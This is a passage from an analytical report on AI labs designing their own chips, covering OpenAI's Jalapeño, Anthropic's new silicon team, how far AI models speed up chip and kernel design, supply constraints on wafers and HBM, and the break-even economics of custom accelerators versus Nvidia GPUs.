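Experience doesn't guarantee success, either. Intel had made chips for decades and still got little from Nervana and Habana, and Rivos's founders came from Apple. The evidence best fits a modest version of the argument, that a new programme probably needs a few people who have done this before, and that plenty of programmes with such people fail for other reasons.

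OpenAI also hasn't yet demonstrated volume production, because Broadcom doesn't expect full output until the first half of 2028, according to All About Circuits.

Anthropic is now trying the same thing. It hired Salek in August 2026, and if it moves as fast as OpenAI did after its first hires, it will tape out a chip around the end of 2027 and have a large fleet in early 2030.

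## Can AI models stand in for scarce chip engineers?

AI models make an experienced chip team faster, but nobody has shown that they can replace one. OpenAI used its models at most stages of Jalapeño's design, and Anthropic is training Claude to do parts of the job, but both still recruit people who have built chips before. The models help most where a computer can check their work quickly and cheaply, which is very hard for some parts of a chip.

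### Why arithmetic circuits came first

A multiplier for BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can test them all. Formal verification tools can also prove that a new circuit always gives the same answers as a simple one that engineers already trust. Design software then estimates the circuit's area and speed. An AI model can therefore generate thousands of multipliers, and software can reject the wrong ones and rank the rest without an engineer reading any of them.

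Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described this kind of search on the company's podcast. According to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he said the team would take components that people had already optimised and "just pour compute into it". The models, he said, found improvements that would have taken human designers weeks.

A memory controller is much harder to check. If it uses 1,000 bits to track requests in progress, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far more than any computer could check one by one. Engineers have to choose the properties that matter, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", and use a tool to prove them. If they forget one, a faulty design can pass.

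| Stage | What AI does | Who reports using it | When a mistake usually shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Tries variations on a simulator | OpenAI | Quickly, if the simulator is accurate |
| Logic design | Writes and rewrites circuit code | OpenAI | In simulation, if the tests are good |
| Arithmetic circuits | Searches for smaller, faster versions | OpenAI, Nvidia | Almost at once |
| Verification | Writes tests and properties to prove | OpenAI, Anthropic (planned) | Sometimes only in silicon |
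| Placement | Positions memory blocks on the die | Google | When layout software checks the result |
| Bring-up | Helps engineers get new chips running | OpenAI | In the lab |

OpenAI described the first two stages in a talk at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team did not fix the whole specification at the start. Engineers repeatedly ran model workloads on the simulator, wrote circuits, measured their size and speed, and changed the design. They wrote the circuits with an internal AI model and XLS, a hardware language that began at Google. The team made major changes up to the day it froze the logic. Late changes are normally risky because each one can invalidate months of testing, so these suggest that the team could retest quickly.

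Public tests of these skills have lagged well behind the models. Nvidia researchers published one of the more thorough ones, CVDP, in June 2025, with 783 problems written by hardware engineers. The best model at the time solved about a third of the code-writing problems on its first attempt, and models did particularly badly at verification and reusing existing code. Those scores are far out of date, but the relative difficulty of the tasks has probably changed less, because verification is hard for the same reason that a memory controller is hard to check.

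### How much did AI improve Jalapeño?

Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI cut the area of the chip's vector units by 8% and of its matrix engines by 10%. The blocks that AI worked on also ran faster and used less power than the initial versions. ServeTheHome mentions a 56% gain over a human baseline on a BF16 multiplier, but doesn't say whether the gain was in area, power or something else.

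OpenAI did not disclose the exact manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind the comparison, and the same circuit can look much better at a higher voltage or a slower clock speed. The baseline is also unclear. Brockman spoke of components that people had already optimised, while Shan and colleagues compare the results with "initial blocks", which engineers would have gone on improving anyway. A 10% gain over a finished human design is much more impressive than the same gain over a first draft.

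Matrix engines that are 10% smaller leave room for about 11% more of them in the same area, but they fill only part of the chip. If they took up 30% of the die and the vector units took up 10%, the two savings together would free 3.8% of the die. That is useful on a die already as large as the foundry can print, but Brockman's phrase "massive area reductions" is generous. The savings explain little of Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times over Blackwell per watt, and they don't help decode, where memory is the limit.

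### How much time did it save?

OpenAI's bigger claim is that AI enabled the team to go from initial design to tape-out in nine months. ServeTheHome says the nine months started with the first logic code. OpenAI's own timeline puts the architecture concept in late 2024, so concept to tape-out took about a year, compared with the 18 to 24 months that Futurum calls fast. That suggests a saving of 6 to 12 months, or only 2 to 8 counting from mid-2024, when SemiAnalysis says design work began.

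AI doesn't explain all of that. In June, OpenAI also credited Broadcom's expertise in implementing chips and close work between its hardware and software engineers. The team included people who had built TPUs, and the chip only had to run models, not train them. Google's first TPU took only 15 months without any of these AI tools, though it was a far simpler chip. Shan and colleagues say Jalapeño's timeline shows that AI speeds up chip design, but one fast project is too little evidence for that, and they also attribute its speed to money and a strong team.

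OpenAI has not published an estimate of how long the chip would have taken without AI. A simple way to find out would be to have two groups of engineers design the same block, with only one group using AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a test.

AI may now be able to do more in chip design than it did for Jalapeño. That chip taped out in November 2025, so the models that helped design it date from 2025 or earlier, and a team starting today has much stronger ones.

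Even so, design is only one part of the schedule. Jalapeño's programme will take about 41 months from the first hires to a large fleet: roughly 7 for hiring and architecture, 9 for design up to tape-out, 6 for making the first chips, and 19 for testing, corrections and the production ramp. If AI halved the design time, the total would fall by 11% to 36.5 months, and if AI eliminated it, the total would still be 32 months.

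### The dispute over AlphaChip

Outsiders have tried before to reproduce an AI chip-design result, from Google's AlphaChip, and the argument that followed is a good reason for caution about company claims. The AlphaChip project began in 2018 and worked on floorplanning, which includes deciding where on the die to put macros, the large blocks of memory that the logic has to reach. Bad positions make the wires longer, which wastes power and slows the chip.

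Google researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on many chip blocks. The agent placed macros one at a time and received a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Anna Goldie, who led the work with Azalia Mirhoseini, says the TPU engineers were "kind of angry" at the first results because the agent was minimising a rough measure of wire length that academics use. The engineers cared about the real wires, timing and power. The two groups then worked out fast approximations of those quantities for the agent to optimise.

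In 2021 the team reported in *Nature* that the method took under six hours to produce floorplans as good as or better than those that took human engineers months. Some of Google's own researchers disagreed. Google declined to publish their paper and in 2022 dismissed the researcher who had led them, saying it had cause.

In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, including Andrew Kahng, published a test of Google's method on public designs, after rebuilding the parts that Google had not released. A commercial placement tool generally did better, and so did simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. The group also found that Google's code started from positions that a commercial tool had produced, which the *Nature* paper had not made clear. Kahng withdrew a friendly commentary he had written on the paper in 2021. *Nature*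 attached a warning to the paper in 2023, then removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in late 2024 that the San Diego group had not trained the agent on other blocks beforehand, although learning from experience was the point of the method. They said the group had also used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on older kinds of chip. They added that the starting positions only helped to group small components and made no real difference.

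Anyone can check the critics' tests, but those tests did not run the method as Google used it. Google's best evidence is on TPU blocks that outsiders can't see. The strongest argument for AlphaChip is that Google's engineers kept choosing it. Goldie says each TPU block has a person or team who is responsible if it fails, and who had to choose the agent's odd, curved layouts over their own. Google has used the method in four generations of TPU, on a growing number of blocks. It reports that the method cut wire length by an average of 3.2% on one fifth-generation chip and 6.2% on Trillium. These gains are useful and about the same size as OpenAI's, but the method is a long way from replacing the physical design team.

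Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design from end to end. They want companies to be able to order custom chips without employing designers, much as TSMC let companies sell chips without owning factories. This is only a plan so far. Sequoia, which published the interview, backs the company.

### Anthropic's 15 engineers

Anthropic's chip programme is much younger than OpenAI's and had no team in April 2026, when Reuters reported that the company was considering a chip. By early July, Anthropic had hired Clive Chan, an engineer from OpenAI's chip programme, and was talking to Samsung about manufacturing, according to *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (Constantin, 2026). It had not decided what the chip would be for, how powerful it would be or how it would fit into a server, and could still drop the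 idea.

On 5 August a spokesperson confirmed the plan to Business Insider and said Anthropic would design the chip together with its future models. Newsquawk's *Anthropic Spokesperson says it is building an in-house Silicon team* paraphrases the rest of the statement, reporting that the chips are for Claude and that the company is hiring engineers with experience "across stack", presumably meaning everything from circuits to software. Amir Salek, whom Anthropic hired later that month to lead the team, spent eight years at Nvidia before running Google's TPU business, according to 鲍 in *Anthropic自研芯片落子* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

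SiliconANGLE reports that, according to a job listing, Anthropic plans to build simulations in which Claude can learn to test new chip designs, with an emphasis on formal verification. This is a sensible place to start because reinforcement learning needs clear results to reward, and a formal tool either proves a property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

In early November, The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* reported that Anthropic was promoting Claude's chip design work ahead of its stock-market flotation. The 15-person chip team said Claude was already speeding up its engineering and design. The chips are meant both to train and to run Claude, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026), so the project is broader than Jalapeño.

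Anthropic's engineers estimate that Claude could make chip design faster than the usual process at Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes notes that they based the comparison on estimates of how those companies work, not on measured times from similar projects, and it gives no figure for the saving. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's, which comes with a finished chip. Nvidia and AMD also design for thousands of customers, so a chip for one company's models should take less work with or without AI. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, because it had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that starts a US share sale, on 26 October.

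24/7 Wall St. comments that 15 people are reportedly enough if the model does the design work, but nobody knows yet because the team has not finished a chip.

Anthropic's spending is more informative than its estimate. The company knows better than anyone how much chip design Claude can do, yet it hired one of the most experienced people in the field and considered paying about $7 billion for MatX, so it evidently still values experience very highly.

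### Where AI helps less

How much labour AI can save depends on verification. If verification takes 60–70% of the engineering effort, as Siemens recommends, then doubling its speed saves 30–35% of the total, while doubling the speed of everything else saves only 15–20%. But a model that writes both a circuit and its tests can misread the specification the same way in both, and the tests will then pass. Chip companies usually guard against this by having different people write the two. Using separate models may help, but models trained on similar data could still share a misunderstanding.

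AI also helps less with the analogue and high-speed circuits that connect a chip to its memory and to other chips. These circuits use continuously varying voltages, and their behaviour depends on temperature, the package and small manufacturing differences. Simulating one accurately takes far longer than checking a multiplier, so a model can try fewer designs. Labs usually get these circuits from a partner such as Broadcom, and better AI does little to reduce that dependence.

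Some faults appear only once a chip has been made. OpenAI says its models helped with bring-up as well as design, and a model can read test records faster than a person can, but it is limited by what the chip records. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's first version offered only limited tracing, the record of what happens inside the chip as it runs, and that tracing is much better in the B0 version. If fixing a fault requires new masks, the team still has to wait months for the foundry, however quickly a model finds the cause.

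Training data is also scarcer than for ordinary software. Foundries give customers their design rules and transistor models under confidentiality agreements, and companies rarely publish the designs of advanced chips. Anthropic has asked several makers of chip-design software for their proprietary data to improve Claude, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic IPO前展示借助Claude加速芯片研发能力，称可缩短定制芯片研发时间* (2026). Ricursive's founders say customers are willing to share data, but the company won't train on it because it wants to keep each customer's designs private. It plans to generate synthetic examples instead. Goldie says this could produce vastly more data than customers could provide, though it isn't yet clear whether synthetic designs teach a model enough about real ones.

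### Nvidia has the same tools

Nvidia has used AI to design arithmetic circuits for years. In 2022, three years before Jalapeño taped out, its researchers described an agent that learned to design adders. The agent's best adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a standard commercial tool. That year's Hopper GPU contained nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI. Nvidia also has decades of its own chip designs to train on, which no lab can match.

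The other tools are for sale. Synopsys and Cadence, whose software almost every chip company uses, have added AI to their products. Mirhoseini expects Ricursive's first customers to be established designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek, followed by companies that have no chip team. Broadcom also helps design Google's TPUs, so whatever it learned from Jalapeño about designing chips faster could benefit OpenAI's competitors.

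If everyone's design cycle gets shorter, Nvidia's new generations will also arrive sooner, and a lab's chip will have to beat a better GPU. A lab still gains, because a small team benefits more from extra labour than a company that already employs thousands of engineers. A lab also knows what its next model will look like, and the later it can change the chip, the better it can fit the chip to that model. Mirhoseini argues that slow chip design prevents such late changes today, but OpenAI provided an early example by changing its chip up to the day of the logic freeze.

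The labs can also use their strongest models before anyone else can buy them, as OpenAI did with its internal model. That lead probably lasts only months, because a lab that sells its models will eventually sell them to Nvidia's engineers.

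## What stands between a working chip and a working fleet?

A lab with a working chip still needs software that makes the chip fast and suppliers who can build hundreds of thousands of them. Software is still the bigger obstacle for most companies, but OpenAI's coding models now write much of the software for its Jalapeño chip, so supply is probably the harder problem for OpenAI. Nvidia has already ordered a huge amount of the memory and packaging that every AI chip needs.

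### What software does a new chip need?

A model is a long series of operations, such as multiplying two matrices, and a chip needs a program called a kernel for each one. A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, gives each core a tile, fetches the numbers shortly before the core needs them and combines the partial results. Two kernels can do the same arithmetic at very different speeds if one leaves the cores waiting for data.

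OpenAI's kernels for Jalapeño run to as many as 3,000 lines each, and they need other software around them. Shan and colleagues describe most of what OpenAI uses:

| Layer | What it does | Usual choice on Nvidia GPUs | OpenAI's choice for Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language | Lets programmers tell each core what to do | CUDA C++ or Triton | Gluon, built on Triton |
| Kernels | Carry out the operations | Nvidia's libraries or the lab's own | Its own, increasingly written by Codex |
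| Serving engine | Batches users' requests and manages their KV caches | vLLM or SGLang | Teacup |
| Debugging tools | Find wrong answers and wasted time | Nvidia's profilers and debuggers | A custom error checker, hardware traces and a simulator |

Many chip companies also write a compiler, which turns any model into kernels automatically. OpenAI seems to rely less on a compiler and tunes each kernel separately.

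Gluon's most unusual feature is how it handles layouts, the rules for which part of the chip holds which element of a matrix. If one kernel stores a matrix by rows and the next reads it by columns, the second multiplies the wrong numbers and may give no error message. OpenAI developed a mathematical description of layouts that lets its tools convert one into another and prove that the conversion is correct.

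OpenAI also runs much of a model as one kernel, nicknamed the gigakernel, that loops on the chip. The host processor therefore doesn't have to launch many small kernels one after another. Those launches are one of the delays that slow a GPU when it serves only a few users.

### What CUDA provides

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, includes a language, libraries and tools that Nvidia has developed for about 20 years. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended its value in an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that so many people have used the code that when a program fails, the mistake is probably the customer's own. Several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use, and every large cloud rents them, so a developer's software can run almost anywhere.

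Huang said that Nvidia assigns an "insane" number of engineers to the AI labs, and that these engineers can often easily double the speed of a lab's software, with gains from 50% to threefold on a particular model or kernel. He named no lab and he sells GPUs, but the claim is plausible, since Nvidia's own software work raised its benchmark scores by up to 1.6 times in five months. For a lab with 100,000 GPUs, doubling their speed is in effect the same as adding another 100,000.

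A lab gives up this help when it moves to its own chip. But Huang's explanation was that Nvidia knows its own architecture best, and by the same reasoning OpenAI knows Jalapeño best. So the help matters more to a lab that rents someone else's chip.

### Labs that write their own kernels

Dwarkesh Patel objected that the biggest customers have to write their own kernels anyway to get the last 5% of performance. About 60% of Nvidia's revenue came from five large cloud companies, and he thought the customers who account for most of the spending could afford to replace CUDA. OpenAI had already created Triton, which can produce kernels for several makers' chips. Huang replied that Nvidia contributes heavily to Triton, and that most of what the cloud companies buy serves outside customers.

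Dylan Patel told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI made its own version of PyTorch long ago, and that Anthropic and other labs also rely little on the public one. Small teams use the public software and mostly run open models, whose shapes suit Nvidia's chips. Patel thinks this is what people mean by a CUDA moat. The moat is a serious problem for anyone selling a new chip to those teams, but much less of one for OpenAI, which will run its own models on its own chip.

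AI has further reduced the work of writing software for a new chip. OpenAI used Codex to get three open models, none of them in Jalapeño's original production plan, running at high performance within two months. Shan and colleagues report that engineers had to guide the early kernel work, but that a larger internal version of Codex later wrote working kernels without the kernel team's help. Over one eight-day period, the team went from running a model across 8 chips to running it across 32, which requires several trays to work together.

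Writing kernels suits AI for the same reason that designing multipliers does. A program can run a new kernel and a slow, simple one on the same inputs, compare the answers and time both kernels, so the model gets a clear result within minutes.

On selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by OpenAI's experts. The gain for a whole model is smaller. If those blocks took up 60% of the running time, making them 1.8 times faster would speed up the model by

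1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1.8) = 1.36 times

and a gain of 1.5 times on the blocks would give 1.25. OpenAI also chose which blocks to report, and its experts had only had working chips for about three months, so their kernels were probably far from finished.

Shan and colleagues tested inference on only three models with short requests, which is too little evidence for their claim that the CUDA moat is "potentially dead". OpenAI says that each new family of models still needs new kernels, and Huang said that Nvidia uses a lot of AI to write its kernels too. A serving engine is also harder to check than a kernel. It has to send each request to a chip that already holds the right KV cache, and routing mistakes may show up only under heavy traffic from real agents.

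### Why training is harder to move than inference

Engineers can check inference on a new chip by running the same trained model on a GPU and comparing the outputs. The chip only has to run the model forwards, so it needs a fairly small set of kernels, which may stay useful for months.

Training also has a backward pass, in which the chips work out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, so nearly every operation needs a second kernel. The changes to the weights are tiny, so training usually needs more precise numbers than inference does. Jalapeño is far slower at 8 bits than at 4. If the model learns badly, the cause could be the researcher's idea, a faulty kernel or a faulty chip, and there is no finished model to compare it with. Huang's argument about trusting the code underneath is strongest here. Researchers also keep changing their models, which is why they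 were slow to adopt Trainium.

Hardware failures matter more in training too. Suppose each chip fails on average once in five years. A group of eight chips answering requests would have a failure about every seven and a half months, and the operator could send its requests to another group. A training run on 100,000 chips would have a failure every 26 minutes, and because the chips work in step, each failure can stop all of them. If restarting takes five minutes and each failure also destroys five minutes of work, the run loses about a third of its time. Large training systems therefore need spare chips, frequent saves and software that can route around a failure, all of which Google and Nvidia have spent years building.

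Few labs plan to make their own training chips. Apart from Google's TPUs, the main known plans are Anthropic's first chip and Meta's Phoebe. OpenAI did not say in August whether Jalapeño's next two generations would train models. Reinforcement learning could be a halfway step to training, because generating the model's many attempts at a task is inference. In principle, Jalapeño could do that part while GPUs update the weights.

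### Why wafers, memory and packaging sell out years ahead

Every advanced AI chip needs wafers from the newest processes, HBM, and packaging that joins the two. New factories for any of these take years to build, and suppliers want firm orders before they invest.

Jalapeño and Rubin both use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Dwarkesh Patel quoted a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would use 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI chipmakers can grow in 2027 partly by taking wafers that phone and computer companies would have used. After that, taking every remaining wafer would increase AI's supply by only 16%, so further growth needs new factories and new lithography machines.

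HBM uses the same wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so AI companies compete for that capacity with phone and laptop makers. *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile* (Scott, 2026) reports that Apple's finance chief said higher memory costs accounted for more than the entire recent fall in the company's adjusted profit margin. A lab ordering HBM for its first chip is unlikely to avoid an increase that a buyer as large as Apple couldn't avoid.

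Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in April that packaging was in fairly good shape after the industry kept doubling capacity for two years. Nvidia is still paying for more. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of packaging, testing, optical parts and substrates (the small circuit boards under the packages). In November, Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. The full increase isn't due until the third quarter of 2028, and no other chip designer can use it.

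Huang said no bottleneck of this kind lasts more than two or three years, because suppliers expand once they can see the demand. Patel answered that some of his other guests tell him the opposite. Even if Huang is right, a generation of a custom chip lasts only about that long, so a shortage that is temporary for the industry could last for most of one chip's production.

### Nvidia's orders

When Huang gave that interview, Nvidia's latest filings showed almost $100 billion of purchase commitments. Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) put them at $279 billion on 26 July. Most of that was for long-term memory contracts with suppliers including Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정's *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (2026). Three months later the total was $390 billion, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

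At the 70% margin that Huang mentioned, Nvidia's cost of sales in that quarter would have been about $35 billion, so $390 billion would pay for nearly three years of production at the same rate. Nvidia expects to grow quickly, so it will use up that amount sooner.

The timing is awkward for new chips such as Jalapeño, which OpenAI plans to ramp up during Nvidia's fiscal year 2028, from about February 2027 to January 2028. As of July, $87 billion of the commitments fell in that year. Scott puts the figure at roughly $203 billion after the November update. Some of Nvidia's agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

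Huang said suppliers invest on his word because they know Nvidia can sell whatever they make. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether this hold on scarce parts was Nvidia's main protection against competitors, and Huang agreed that others would find it hard to copy. A lab can promise to buy only as much as it can use itself.

### How a lab gets a place in the queue

A lab can secure manufacturing capacity through its design partner. OpenAI secured its capacity at TSMC through Broadcom, which is a far larger customer than a lab with one new chip because it also works on Google's TPUs. But when parts run short, OpenAI presumably has to compete with Google and Anthropic for Broadcom's share.

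Memory makers also deal with labs directly. In October 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's data centres, and OpenAI mentioned a target of 900,000 wafers a month. A letter of intent doesn't oblige either side to trade, and the figure covers all kinds of memory, so it is weak evidence of how much HBM Jalapeño will get. Samsung is reportedly the chip's HBM4 supplier, and Shan and colleagues think this is likely. Samsung also runs a foundry and a packaging business, so it could offer a lab all three scarce inputs, which may be partly why Anthropic has talked to it about manufacturing.

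OpenAI has done well so far. Shan and colleagues note that its Jalapeño chip will be among the first to use HBM4 after Nvidia's and AMD's, ahead of chips from Google and Amazon, whose programmes are much older. Nvidia's orders evidently haven't shut out newcomers that have enough money and a strong partner.

Having its own chip also lets OpenAI draw on Broadcom's allocation of wafers and memory as well as Nvidia's. In the short term, this shifts supply between buyers without increasing the total. Jalapeño produces about as many tokens per gigabyte of HBM as Blackwell does at full throughput, so if memory is the limit, the main benefit to OpenAI is a larger share of the memory.

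### Jalapeño's ramp

Nvidia's Rubin taped out only a month before OpenAI's Jalapeño, but it is about a year ahead in production. Nvidia began shipping Rubin systems in volume in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and sold $20 billion of them that quarter, while OpenAI expects to make most of its chips in late 2027.

Nvidia had ordered its parts well in advance, and its customers knew what to expect. Large cloud companies got Rubin into production in about a month, which Kerravala says is half the time they needed for Blackwell. Nobody has run a fleet of Jalapeño racks before, so OpenAI's first deployments will probably go more slowly.

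| Stage | Planned timing | Size |
|---|---|---|
| First deployment | End of 2026 | A limited number of systems |
| Next goal | No public date | 100 megawatts, or about 80,000 chips |
| Most of the first production ramp | Late 2027 | Not public |
| Full output, according to Broadcom | First half of 2028 | Not public |
| End of the Broadcom agreement | End of 2029 | 10 gigawatts |

The last step is by far the largest. Suppose OpenAI has one gigawatt running at the end of 2027, ten times its first goal. It would then have to add nine gigawatts in 24 months, or 375 megawatts a month. At Jalapeño's power draw, that is about 2,300 pairs of racks and 300,000 chips every month. Ten gigawatts of Jalapeños would be about 8 million chips, which would need as much HBM as 6 million of Nvidia's GB300 packages. Later generations will make up part of the total and may use more power per chip, so the actual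 number of chips should be lower.

Volumes like this are possible. Dylan Patel guessed that Google would be making more than 10 million TPUs about two years from now. But Google took a decade to reach that scale, and OpenAI is giving itself about three years from its first deployment. OpenAI seems more likely to miss the 2029 date by a year or more than to meet it, even if nothing serious goes wrong with the chip.

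### Yield, failures and buildings

Jalapeño's die is about as large as lithography machines can print, so defects will be common. If defects fall at random and average 0.7 per die, 50% of dies will have none and 35% will have exactly one. OpenAI designed the chip so that it can switch off a faulty core or memory channel and still use the rest. If this made every die with a single defect usable, the usable share would rise from 50% to about 85%. The real gain is smaller because some defects will hit parts that have no spare.

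Failures after packaging cost more because the die is already attached to its memory. If one package in 20 fails, OpenAI loses 5% of its HBM as well as the dies in those packages.

Chips will keep failing once the fleet is running. At the earlier assumption of one failure per chip every five years, the 80,000 chips in the first 100 megawatts would have about 44 failures a day. New chips often fail at a higher rate in their first months. Cables and switches fail too, and each Jalapeño rack has more than 8,000 pairs of copper wires connecting its chips to the switches. OpenAI has built in spare capacity at the tray level. In August it was still qualifying the chip for production and had not yet tested the B0 version.

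The last hurdle is getting data centers built and running. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that the shortage of plumbers and electricians was the hardest to fix, and he worried more about energy policy than about chip supply. OpenAI is also trying to shorten the time between a rack's delivery and its first useful work.

Power planning can also waste capacity. If OpenAI reserved the full 50 kilowatts for every host rack, instead of the roughly 31 that each one draws, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 555 pairs of racks rather than 625, and nearly 9,000 fewer chips. The operator can reclaim most of the unused power once it has enough experience to trust the lower figure.

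A data centre delay also hurts a custom chip more than a GPU. Huang said that when one customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may supply another customer first. Jalapeño has only one customer, so its chips would sit in a warehouse while newer GPUs came onto the market.

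## How many chips must a lab use before its own design pays?

A lab recovers the cost of designing a chip after using roughly 30,000 to 200,000 of them, provided the chip is clearly cheaper than GPUs for the same work. The largest labs plan to use far more than that, so the design cost rarely determines whether their chips pay off. If the chip isn't cheaper for the same work, no quantity is enough, unless the lab is short of electricity or can't buy the GPUs at all.

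### What the supplier keeps

A seller's gross margin is the share of the price left after paying for manufacture, so

price = making cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Jensen Huang's figures, 70% for Nvidia and 65% for design partners such as Broadcom, leave a lab a saving of only 14%.

Nvidia's latest accounts show a larger gap than the one Huang gave. The company reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Data-centre products brought in about 93% of its revenue (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026), so this figure is a fair guide to the margin on AI GPUs.

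Broadcom's margin is harder to determine. On its September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, chief financial officer Amie Thuener first gave the chip division's gross margin as 76%, which would have been higher than Nvidia's, and later corrected it to 67%. The corrected figure fits the division's operating costs of 6% of revenue and operating profit of 61%, which add up to 67%.

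At those margins, a GPU that sells for 100 costs about 25 to make, and Broadcom would charge 76 for a chip that costs the same to make. The lab would save 24%, compared with 14% on Huang's numbers.

The saving on custom accelerators is probably even larger. They make up only about 59% of the chip division's revenue, and Thuener said the company's overall margin falls as their share grows. At a 60% margin, the price would be 63. But she also attributed the falling margin to the growing amount of memory in each accelerator. If Broadcom resells memory at a small markup, its percentage margin falls while its profit on each chip stays the same.

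The gap may also narrow soon. Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Broadcom's forecast implies a margin of about 66% on its chips, if its software margin stays the same. At those margins, a lab would save 16%, close to Huang's figure. A narrower gap doesn't mean that GPUs are getting cheaper, as Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its next fiscal year.

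### Is a custom chip half the cost of a GPU?

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, made a much larger claim on the same call, that Jalapeño could run OpenAI's models and others "at half the cost of a GPU". He seems to have meant the price of the hardware, not the cost of each token.

The claim is believable for the hardware. Margins alone can't explain it, because Broadcom's would have to be about 50%. But Jalapeño also contains less hardware than Nvidia's GB300, with one compute die instead of two, and 25% less HBM. In OpenAI's tests on the two larger models, it produced about 80% as many tokens per package as the GB300 at full throughput. At half the price, its chip cost per token would be about 37% lower. Shan and colleagues found Jalapeño about level with Rubin on tokens per dollar, although Jalapeño was running without speculative decoding.

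Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated on the call that Broadcom's forecasts imply $11–12 billion of revenue for each gigawatt its customers plan to install. He said a competitor had suggested about $40 billion, and Tan replied that this proved his point.

The comparison shows less than that, because the two figures probably cover different things. Nvidia sells most of the rack, including ordinary processors and network equipment, while OpenAI's racks come from Celestica and use AMD's processors. It is unclear how much memory Broadcom's figure includes. Millward (2026) reports in *Broadcom Q3 Results* that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, which seems to conflict with Thuener's explanation of the margin. Tan also warned that some of the planned gigawatts might not be ready in time, in which case revenue per installed gigawatt would be higher.

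A better guide may be the $35 billion that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged in June for a one-gigawatt deployment by Anthropic. The saving is 12.5% if that money buys about the same equipment as Nvidia's $40 billion, and larger if it also pays for buildings or power equipment.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a lab pays a one-off design cost F and then a price P for each custom chip. Each chip does q times the work of a GPU that costs G, so it saves the lab qG of GPU purchases. The lab gets its money back when

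number of chips = F ÷ (qG − P)

For example, take a design cost of $1 billion, a GPU price of $40,000, a custom chip price of $24,000 and a relative performance of 0.8. These are illustrative values. Each chip replaces $32,000 worth of GPUs and saves $8,000, so the lab needs 125,000 chips. The result depends heavily on q:

| Relative performance (q) | GPU spending avoided per chip | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
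|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $16,000 | −$8,000 | Never pays |
| 0.6 | $24,000 | 0 | Never pays |
| 0.7 | $28,000 | $4,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.8 | $32,000 | $8,000 | 125,000 |
| 1.0 | $40,000 | $16,000 | 62,500 |

The design cost matters less than q. The low and high estimates for one generation, $320 million and about $1.2 billion, put the break-even point at 40,000 and 148,000 chips. Halving the design cost halves the number of chips needed, but if q drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the design doesn't break even at any volume.

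The chip's performance relative to the GPU must exceed P ÷ G before the lab can recover any of its design cost. Huang and Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about this minimum. Patel's claim that a custom chip could be 70% worse implies a minimum of 0.3, while Huang's figure of a 65% margin for the design partner raises it to 0.86. Based on the latest accounts, it is about 0.76 for a chip that costs as much to make as the GPU.

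### A generation late

If the chip arrives a generation late, q might halve from 0.8 to 0.4, since Rubin roughly doubled the GB300's output per megawatt at ordinary speeds. Each chip would then cost the lab $8,000 more than the GPUs it replaces, so a lab that bought 125,000 of them would lose $1 billion on top of the design cost.

The new GPU would probably cost more than the old one, which slightly improves the case for the custom chip. But even at $60,000 per GPU, 0.4 of a GPU is worth $24,000, the price of the custom chip. The lab would break even on the hardware and never recover the design cost. The sensible decision would then be to cancel the chip, even though the lab has already spent the design money.

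### Trying it with published prices

GPU makers and labs rarely publish what they pay per chip, but SemiAnalysis has estimated the hourly cost of owning and running some of them. Google pays about $1.03 an hour for an Ironwood TPU, and an outside buyer pays about $1.73 for Nvidia's B200. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 5% more tokens than the B200, so it saves

1.05 × $1.73 − $1.03 = $0.79 an hour

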